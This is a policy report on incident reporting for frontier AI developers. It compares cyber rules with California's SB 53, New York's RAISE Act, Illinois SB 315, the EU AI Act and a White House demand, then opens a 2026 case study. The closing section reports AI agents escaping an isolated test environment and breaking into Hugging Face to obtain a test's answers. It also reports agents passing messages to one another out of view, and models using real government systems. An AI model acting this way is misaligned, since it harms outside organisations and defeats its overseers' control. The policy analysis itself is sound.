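# Applying cyber incident reporting design to frontier AI developers

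## What is incident reporting, and how do the cyber rules work?

Incident reporting means that an organization notifies a designated authority when a harmful or dangerous event has occurred. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on it for decades. More recently, governments have written many such rules for cyberattacks. A bank or pipeline operator that discovers intruders in its network, for example, has a fixed number of hours to tell the government. Since 2025, legislators have started to write comparable rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The cyber rules are the obvious template, but whether they are a good one depends on what their designers wanted them to achieve.

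Frontier developers are firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify them by training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make a model, and some add a revenue test. There are very few frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for them, has six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is not a full list, since the forum hopes to bring other frontier companies into its work.

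### Reporting, sharing and responding

People often use "incident reporting" to mean any flow of information about things going wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that this usage combines.

In incident reporting, a firm formally notifies a government body of an event that meets criteria set in advance. The obligation usually comes from law, although a firm can also report voluntarily. Reporting differs from information sharing and incident response. Suppose a developer discovers that a group of users has used its model for crime. If the event meets the criteria, the developer reports it to the government body. Its staff share information when they tell their counterparts at other developers what pattern to look for. This sharing is continuous, runs in several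 directions and depends on trust. Incident response includes closing the accounts, working out what the users obtained and repairing the safeguard. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead that work, with outside help if they need it.

The distinction matters because companies will share less if joining a sharing group exposes them to reporting duties. The forum has an interest in this, since its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use what they receive only for safety and security. The forum also proposes using voluntary channels for near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and other weak signals, and keeping mandatory reports for events above a defined threshold. A duty to report does not by itself give the authority staff who can act on the reports.

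Some of this advice suits the forum's members, who would have to file the reports, and is open to debate. The brief favors narrow definitions, drafted with input from the firms that must report, and timelines that leave room for thorough analysis. But the three-way distinction predates the AI debate. When Congress was considering a cyber reporting bill in 2021, industry testimony by Miller (2021) distinguished incident reporting from sharing threat information and from data breach notification, in which an organization gives details of unauthorized access to people's personal data to protect their privacy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has drawn a similar distinction between notification, reporting and sharing.

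The main cyber laws oblige the authority that receives an incident report to send something back, either to the reporter or to others at risk. The forum describes reporting as generally one-way, from industry to authority, which is true of the notice itself but not of a well-designed system.

### Five choices

Every reporting rule settles five questions, whether or not its drafters thought about them separately:

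1. Who has to report?
2. What event counts?
3. When is the report due, and from what moment does the clock run?
4. What protection does the reporter get?
5. What does the authority do with the report?

*Federal Cyber Incident and Breach Reporting* (2022), by the Washington think tank R Street, charts every US federal reporting requirement that existed or was proposed at the time. Its columns cover much the same things: each rule's scope or intent, its threshold, its timeline, and whether disclosure is private or public.

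Four rules show how far the answers can differ. CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, is the US law for sectors such as energy and health care. Reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal civilian cyberdefense agency. NIS2 is the European Union (EU) directive on network and information security, which each member state writes into national law. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, is the EU regulation for the financial sector. The fourth is a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets.

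| Rule | Who reports | What event | When the report is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | Critical infrastructure organizations, as CISA's final rule will define them | A substantial cyber incident; any ransom payment after a ransomware attack | 72 hours after the organization reasonably believes the incident occurred; 24 hours after it pays a ransom | CISA |
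| NIS2 (EU) | "Essential" and "important" entities | A significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware; notification within 72 hours; final report at one month | The national response team or competent authority |
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms | A major technology-related incident | Initial, intermediate and final reports; separate technical standards fix the time limits | The firm's financial supervisor |
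| SEC rule (US) | Listed companies | A cyber incident material to investors | Four business days after the company determines that the incident is material | The public |

The rules differ in what starts the clock as well as in how long it runs. CIRCIA's 72 hours start when an organization reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred, so noticing something odd is not enough to start them. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), also forbids CISA to require the report any sooner. The deadline for reporting a ransom payment runs from when the ransom is paid, which takes no judgment to establish, and it applies even if the attack itself was not reportable. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of the organization becoming aware of the incident. The SEC's four days start only when the company determines that its incident is material.

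Two of these laws, NIS2 and DORA, also require reporting in stages, with a short notice first and fuller reports later. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, NIS2 requires an early warning, an incident notification and a report at one month. DORA has its own three stages. CIRCIA partly achieves the same effect through supplements. The first report need contain only what is "applicable and available", but the organization must promptly send a supplement whenever substantial new or different information becomes available, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved.

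Congress left CISA to decide which organizations must report, using three criteria: how much damage a disruption of the organization would do to the country, how likely a malicious actor is to target it, and how much an attack on it would help to disrupt infrastructure. Both CIRCIA and NIS2 define a reportable incident mainly by its effects. In the NIS2 text, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, an incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe operational disruption or financial loss to the entity, or considerable damage to other people. This definition covers some events that have not yet hurt anyone.

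The rules differ most in how they protect organizations that report. CIRCIA restricts what governments may do with a report, including using it to regulate the organization that filed it. The SEC's rule offers no such protection, and could not, because its purpose is to make the disclosure public for investors. Publication can work against others with an interest in the incident, such as law enforcement, because attackers can read the filing too. *‘Cyclops Blink’ Shows Why the SEC’s Proposed Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule Could Undermine the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Hondagneu-Messner, McInerney and Raul, 2022) criticized the proposed rule for having no exception for active law enforcement investigations. The final version, in 2023, allowed a delay if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

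CIRCIA sets out what CISA must do after it receives a report. The agency must immediately check whether the incident is part of a continuing threat and, if so, send anonymized technical indicators and defensive measures to others who may be exposed. It must pass the report to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours, publish anonymized findings every quarter and brief congressional leaders every month. It must also review the most serious incidents and circulate ways to prevent similar ones.

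NIS2 gives reporting entities more help. Article 23, reproduced in Advisera's *NIS 2 Chapter 4 Article 23*, requires the authority to respond to them, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning, with initial feedback and, if they ask, advice on containing the damage.

Both laws let authorities act against organizations that don't report, but in different ways. If CISA has reason to believe that an organization has failed to report an incident, it may ask for information. If it doesn't get an adequate answer within 72 hours, it may issue a subpoena, which the Attorney General can enforce in court. Under the official text of NIS2 on EUR-Lex, the maximum fine for an essential entity that breaches the reporting article must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Failure to notify a significant incident always counts as a serious infringement.

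### Where CIRCIA stands

CIRCIA is the law Americans most often mean by cyber incident reporting, though it has not yet produced any mandatory reports. Two attacks prompted it. In 2020 the US government learned that Russian intelligence had entered its networks through software updates from a company called SolarWinds, and in 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel. Both attacks raised fears that the government was missing major incidents because reporting was voluntary, as Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) recounts, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency.

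Congress passed the law in March 2022 but left the definitions to CISA. The agency had two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. It published the proposal in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it also missed a May 2026 target, and that in July the government named September instead. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The review can take up to 90 days, or until the end of December. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

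The delay has much to do with the rule's scope. CISA proposed to cover any organization in 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet sector-specific criteria. One security executive put the total at about 316,000 organizations. The proposal drew hundreds of comments, and in June 2026 the agency held a round of town halls, which *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) summarizes for corporate clients. Many speakers wanted CISA to drop the size test, and several warned that the definition of an incident would overwhelm the agency with low-value reports. CISA repeatedly asked speakers for specific replacement wording but committed to very little.

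So AI legislators can use CIRCIA as an example of how careful drafters answered the five questions. For now, any evidence about how well such answers work has to come from regimes that already apply, such as NIS2, DORA and the SEC's rule.

### What is a report for?

The other complaint about CIRCIA is that it adds another reporting requirement to the many that already exist. A federal council counted 22 agencies with cyber incident reporting requirements, using 13 forms and 10 websites. Only three of the 22 accepted another agency's form. Healey (2026) quotes these figures from a 2023 federal report in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, a November 12 article in the national security publication *Lawfare*. He adds that they leave out state data breach laws and other countries' rules, such as India's six-hour deadline.

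The usual remedy is harmonization, in which agencies agree on a form and a deadline. CIRCIA attempts this by exempting an organization from reporting to CISA if it already owes another federal agency substantially similar information on a substantially similar schedule, and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. But as Fein and colleagues point out, the proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has promised better harmonization, saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). That same week, Geller (2026) reported in *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* that representatives of three infrastructure sectors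 were still telling Congress's audit office about conflicting and redundant rules.

Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who helped found the White House's cyber office, thinks efforts to harmonize reporting rules will fail until governments work out why they want each report and which decision it should inform. That decision determines how soon the report has to arrive and which fields the form needs. Until they identify it, agencies are negotiating over deadlines that none of them can justify.

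*Drivers of Disharmony in U.S. Cyber Regulations* (Healey and Dab, 2024) compares two uses of the same kind of report. When ransomware stopped Colonial Pipeline, the Department of Homeland Security needed to know immediately so it could judge the danger to public health and safety and watch for trouble in other sectors. Someone building actuarial tables for cyber insurance, or studying which security controls work, can wait weeks or months. CIRCIA lists both kinds of purpose and sets the same 72-hour deadline for both. The SEC's four-day deadline has even less to do with cybersecurity. The commission adopted it because it already gave companies four days to disclose any other material event.

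This diagnosis seems right, though a little unfair to CIRCIA. The statute does not strictly require a finished analysis in three days, because the first report can be incomplete and supplements must follow. CISA made that point at the town halls when speakers complained about the deadline. But CIRCIA uses the same list of contents for urgent questions and those that can wait. NIS2 comes closer to what Healey is asking for, with a 24-hour warning suited to alerting people and a one-month report suited to explaining what went wrong.

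Healey and Dab accept that a rule tailored to a sector's risks may be worth the trouble it causes. Their stronger objection is to differences between rules that have no reason behind them. For example, when thieves steal health information, some US states give a company one day to notify and others give 90, though every state aims to protect its residents.

For frontier AI, four purposes cover most of what a government might want from a report.

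- Warning others. The authority needs a rough description fast, and can live with mistakes in it, because the value lies in reaching the next target before the attacker does.
- Helping the reporter, or others whom the incident touches, to respond. This is also urgent, and it needs a named contact and an authority with something to offer.
- Learning. Here the authority wants causes, and comparable facts across many incidents, and it can wait for them. Quarterly summaries under CIRCIA and the anonymized statistics that EU states compile every three months serve this end.
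- Holding to account. A regulator, a court or the public uses the report to judge whether the organization behaved properly. Speed matters less than accuracy and preserved evidence.

Disclosure can serve the last two together. DFRLab's *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023) cites research suggesting that disclosure requirements push companies to invest more in security and reduce their later risk, but notes that the size of the effect is disputed.

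Accountability, however, conflicts with the first two purposes. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it will write less, later, and through lawyers. This can happen even when the expectation is mistaken. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, complained in September 2026 that companies were holding back because they misunderstood what the bureau does with incident data, which it uses to help victims as well as to investigate. He urged them to "share until it hurts" (Starks, 2026, *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*). CIRCIA restricts how reports can be used, giving up some accountability to encourage candor.

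### The reporter as victim

That bargain rests on the assumption, natural in cybersecurity, that the organization filing the report is usually the victim of someone else's attack.

CIRCIA's wording assumes that the reporting organization is the victim. One provision deals with a covered entity that "is the victim of a covered cyber incident", and another protects "victim information" in published statistics. Reports must describe, where applicable, the weaknesses the attacker exploited, the defenses in place and the techniques used, and must give any identifying details of whoever seems to be responsible. The form that CISA introduced for voluntary and federal reports in November 2026 reflects the same assumption. It has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and it describes what happened using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue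 of how adversaries behave. Of these categories, only insider threats involve a culprit within the organization, and even then the organization is treated as the victim.

Much of the design follows from treating the reporting organization as a victim. Victims deserve help, so the authority offers it. Punishing them for coming forward would be unfair and unwise, so the law limits what regulators can do with the report. The attacker will probably use the same tools against others, so a quick warning helps other potential targets. The victim and the authority also want broadly the same thing, which is to get the intruder out. The victim may be embarrassed or afraid of lawsuits, but it gains nothing from the attack continuing.

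An organization that reports a cyber incident is not always simply a victim. When a thief steals a hospital's patient records, the hospital is a victim, but its patients may reasonably feel that the hospital has wronged them. NIS2 allows for this. Its fines apply to poor security as well as to missing reports, and its definition of a significant incident does not require an attacker. The entity states in its early warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The SEC's rule also puts little weight on whether the company is a victim, since investors lose money whoever is to blame. Even so, the central case in all of these regimes is an organization under attack from outside.

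A frontier developer can be a victim in this sense, for example when thieves copy its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system. Its position is different when its own AI agent, without being instructed to, exceeds the limits its operator set and breaks into someone else's computers. In that case there is no intruder to expel, the developer built the system that did the damage, and its engineers hold most of the evidence. The injured party may be an outside organization that does not yet know anything has happened.

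## What must frontier AI developers report today?

Two laws already require frontier developers to report AI incidents: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will also require reporting from January 1, 2027. The White House has also demanded immediate disclosure, but it has cited no statute that requires it. Ordinary cyber law still applies too. For example, the SEC's rule requires a listed developer to tell investors about a material cyberattack.

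Even so, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies decide how, when and what to report after their AI systems break out. The wording of the laws largely explains why.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. All of these frontier developers must report incidents. Some other duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

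The reportable event is a critical safety incident. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI laws, recognizes four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
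4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Two of these depend on the act's demanding definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer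 or user. The definition excludes harms to which the model made no material contribution, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

In practice, this leaves out many incidents that a cybersecurity official would expect to hear about. If a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's most capable model and nobody has yet been physically harmed, the theft is not a critical safety incident. If an agent escapes its operator's limits and destroys $50 million worth of data, that is not a critical safety incident either, unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the act describes. The act does not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques", so developers must interpret both terms themselves.

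SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" a second time, slightly more broadly, in its whistleblower provisions. There, unauthorized access to weights also counts if it leads to property damage or loss. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, because the provisions cover staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't affect what the company must report.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI point out that three of the four categories require actual harm. Only the deception category can cover events without it, and an event must meet all of that category's conditions. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), they doubt that this category covered even the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials later said that the breach fell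 below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

The definition fits awkwardly with the legislature's findings, which describe timely reporting as a way to keep authorities promptly informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A report that comes after someone has died can help with an ongoing risk but is less useful for an emerging one.

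#### Deadlines, contents and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. This urgent notice need not go to the Office of Emergency Services.

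The office's reporting form must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, which means the developer's own use, as opposed to its customers'.

That is much less than CIRCIA requires. The list does not include the cause, the safeguards that failed, the people affected or what the developer has done in response, although a developer could choose to include all of these in its short statement. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, whereas CIRCIA requires such updates.

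Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The office or the state attorney general can share developers' reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must also produce an annual summary, without names, of the incidents it has reviewed.

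SB 53 also requires regular reports, even when nothing has gone wrong. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large frontier developer must send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries give the state some information about models that the public cannot use. But the duty applies to "any assessment", and the act sets no minimum standard for one, although the developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses internal-use risk. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of arrangement can backfire, because a company that does less assessment has less to disclose.

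The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer must report but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't. For a company just over the $500 million revenue line, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the share is far smaller for the leading labs. Fines for essential entities under NIS2 can reach 2%. The fine alone seems unlikely to persuade a leading lab to file a report it wanted to avoid, though the embarrassment of a lawsuit might.

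California has limited room to adjust any of this without new legislation. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this duty does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, calls the law a critical first step and says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

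### New York and Illinois

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws share a "core regulatory template." This is almost literally true of incident reporting. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk and its four-category definition of a critical safety incident. They also kept the 10²⁶ compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold.

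New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, had a broader definition. It covered stolen or escaped model weights and autonomous behavior that no user had requested, provided the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The governor signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the resulting amendment reached the legislature on January 6, 2026. It repealed the original text and replaced it with the California-style version.

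New York kept a much shorter deadline than California's. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger carries over unchanged, as do the four items on the form and the provision that developers may, but need not, amend a report.

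Reports in New York go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, and this office has more to work with than its Californian counterpart:

- It can make rules, and may consider requiring further information after a critical safety incident. New York could therefore fill out the thin list of contents without going back to the legislature.
- It has to agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. In California the developer simply chooses its own reasonable schedule and tells the state.
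- Large developers pay for its running costs and must give it three named contacts, so that somebody answers when it calls.

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the fines apply only to large developers.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act also gives developers 72 hours to report, but the clock has only one trigger, which is when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The fines match New York's. Developers must send each report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, who is the only official who can sue them under the act.

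Lawyers have paid most attention to the annual audits that Illinois requires and the other two states do not. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the act as a whole takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that the audit covers the framework requirements, which include having a process for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. The auditor has no duty to check whether the developer actually reported the incidents it should have, because a different section of the act covers reporting.

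Some summaries make these laws sound broader than they are. For instance, MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control among the reportable events, but omits the condition that someone must have died or been injured. Companies that relied on such a summary would report more than the laws require, which is probably the safer error, while officials would expect reports that no one has to send.

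### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" that place those models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American states. Article 55 requires these providers to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

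A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death meets the definition, and so does serious property damage well below a billion dollars. But the definition has no equivalent of the American deception category, so if a model deceives its developer and the developer catches it before any harm follows, nothing on the list obviously applies.

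"Without undue delay" leaves a company guessing, so the details come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act, and those that don't, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show compliance some other way. Its safety and security chapter sets a deadline for the first report according to the kind of harm:

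- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying out its own
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. A power cut must be reported sooner than a death, which makes sense if the early report is meant to contain damage that could spread. The AI Act sets the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The code adds the five-day deadline for security breaches, which covers events that the act's list of harms does not clearly include. A signatory would have to report stolen weights to Brussels within five days, while California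 would require a report only if someone was hurt.

After the initial report, the code requires the developer to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The required contents go well beyond California's four items. They include the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response, an analysis of the root cause, and any related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as near misses. The developer writes the reports itself, and GovAI notes that the EU regime does not require an independent external investigation.

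The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. GovAI records that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. Such reports may eventually help American officials too, since Arnold and Llerena note that the act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries that sign suitable agreements.

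### The White House demand

Congress has not passed a reporting law for frontier developers. The nearest thing to a federal rule is a statement the White House's Super Intelligence Force issued on October 9, 2026. President Trump had set up this task force a few days earlier, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair. The immediate cause was Anthropic's disclosure that models it was testing had used real government systems, including a public State Department website where one submitted 20 visa applications.

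The task force's leaders responded that "SI companies", short for super intelligence companies, "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and then remedy any harm, and that this process "is not optional". They also told Anthropic to be fully open with the organizations involved and with the public, and said they expected all companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the full statement and described it as a mandate, but noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be.

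The demand does not appear to be legally binding. The statement cites no statute or regulation, though it mentions a memorandum of understanding between the president and the leading labs. This appears to be the accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". The statement does not define "incident", so a literal reading might include a chatbot's wrong answer. It also does not say when the period for reporting "immediately" begins. A company therefore cannot look up what it must report or when. A prudent company will still take the demand seriously, because the people behind it include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official, whose agencies could apply pressure through their own powers and contracts.

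At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards) and other problems. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology in general. The officials did not discuss new laws or rules.

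The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks this sequence may matter more than the visa applications that set it off, because dealing with AI harms will be easier if everyone works from the same factual record. That hope is reasonable, but the record will be shared only if companies report the same kinds of event, and so far the federal government has not told them which kinds to report.

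The administration's tone may have softened from "not optional" to "voluntarily" in about five weeks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software vendor's news blog, reports that in mid-November the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily disclose critical incidents. The post relies on an unnamed official, so it deserves some caution.

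States could still give federal guidance legal force. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office may each accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own reporting rule, if its standards are at least substantially equivalent and it aims to address catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the federal version violates state law if it then fails to do so. New York would also require copies of any reports the developer sends to the federal government. Illinois will accept only a federal regime that includes independent audits. So if Michael's process is specific enough, California and New York could make it enforceable without any action by Congress.

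### What came from cyber law

The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, together with its trigger, is the clearest borrowing from cyber incident reporting. The clock starts when a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, much as it does under CIRCIA. In New York, a "determination" that an incident has occurred can also start the clock. The state's Department of Financial Services already requires banks and insurers to notify it within 72 hours of determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred. The provisions that let a federal report stand in for a state one resemble CIRCIA's exemption for duplicate reports. CIRCIA also has similar provisions for keeping reports out of public records and publishing only anonymized summaries. The European code borrows more from the staged reports of NIS2 and DORA.

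MS Law Group compares the Illinois rules to state data breach notification laws, except that a model's behavior, rather than compromised personal data, triggers the reporting. The comparison holds for the deadlines but not for who must be notified, since none of the three state acts requires a developer to notify affected parties. Of the American measures, only the White House statement calls for that.

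The states left out most of the provisions that support reporting in CIRCIA. They did not copy its limits on how governments use reports, so nothing in the three acts stops an attorney general from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. The acts also do not give the agencies that receive AI reports an equivalent of CISA's subpoena power, or require them to warn others at risk or help the developer respond. Unlike NIS2, the acts do not cover events that could cause serious damage but have not yet done so.

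The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk and the deception category have no obvious source in cyber law. Unlike the 72-hour clock, both suit an organization that may be reporting on its own product.

| Rule | Who reports | What event | Deadline | Required contents | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risk, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
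| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Same as California, but the office can add to them | Office in the Department of Financial Services; same rule for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Same as California | Emergency management agency and attorney general; same rule for imminent risk | Same as New York |
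| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2, 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; for signatories of the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, then updates and a final report | For signatories: harm, chain of events, model, response and root cause | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
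| White House statement (October 2026) | All "SI companies" | "Incidents involving their models", with no definition | "Immediately" | None specified | Reporting process still in design | None specified |

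## What happened when AI incidents met these rules in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform that hosts AI models and datasets. California's reporting law had been in force for six months by then, and the EU's reporting duty for almost a year. OpenAI told the public what its agents had done, although no American law clearly required it to. Other developers disclosed incidents over the following months, and it was doubtful whether anyone had to report most of those either.

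### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an autonomous AI agent system that had taken many thousands of actions over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' or partners' data. It reported the break-in to law enforcement, hired outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens.

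A cybersecurity official would recognize this as a good early report. It explains how the attacker got in, what it reached, how the company responded and what users should do. But Hugging Face did not know which model was driving the agents, and wrongly guessed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download.

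OpenAI did not know either. According to its later technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to unusual activity in the company's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the break-in. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. The connection was fairly clear once the companies compared their findings.

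In its first post about the incident, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To measure how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block such work and confined the agents to an isolated test environment. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described its findings as preliminary.

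OpenAI then voluntarily did much of what staged reporting rules require. On July 28 it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype, never meant for release, which it had since deactivated. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, and OpenAI said it was notifying the service owners directly. A day later it said its outside helpers were the security company CrowdStrike and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, which were to assess how the models had behaved.

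Some of the most important facts came only with the technical report, which shows that OpenAI had several warnings before the breach:

- In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service, and some reached the internet when they should not have. An internal team noticed some of this around May 26.
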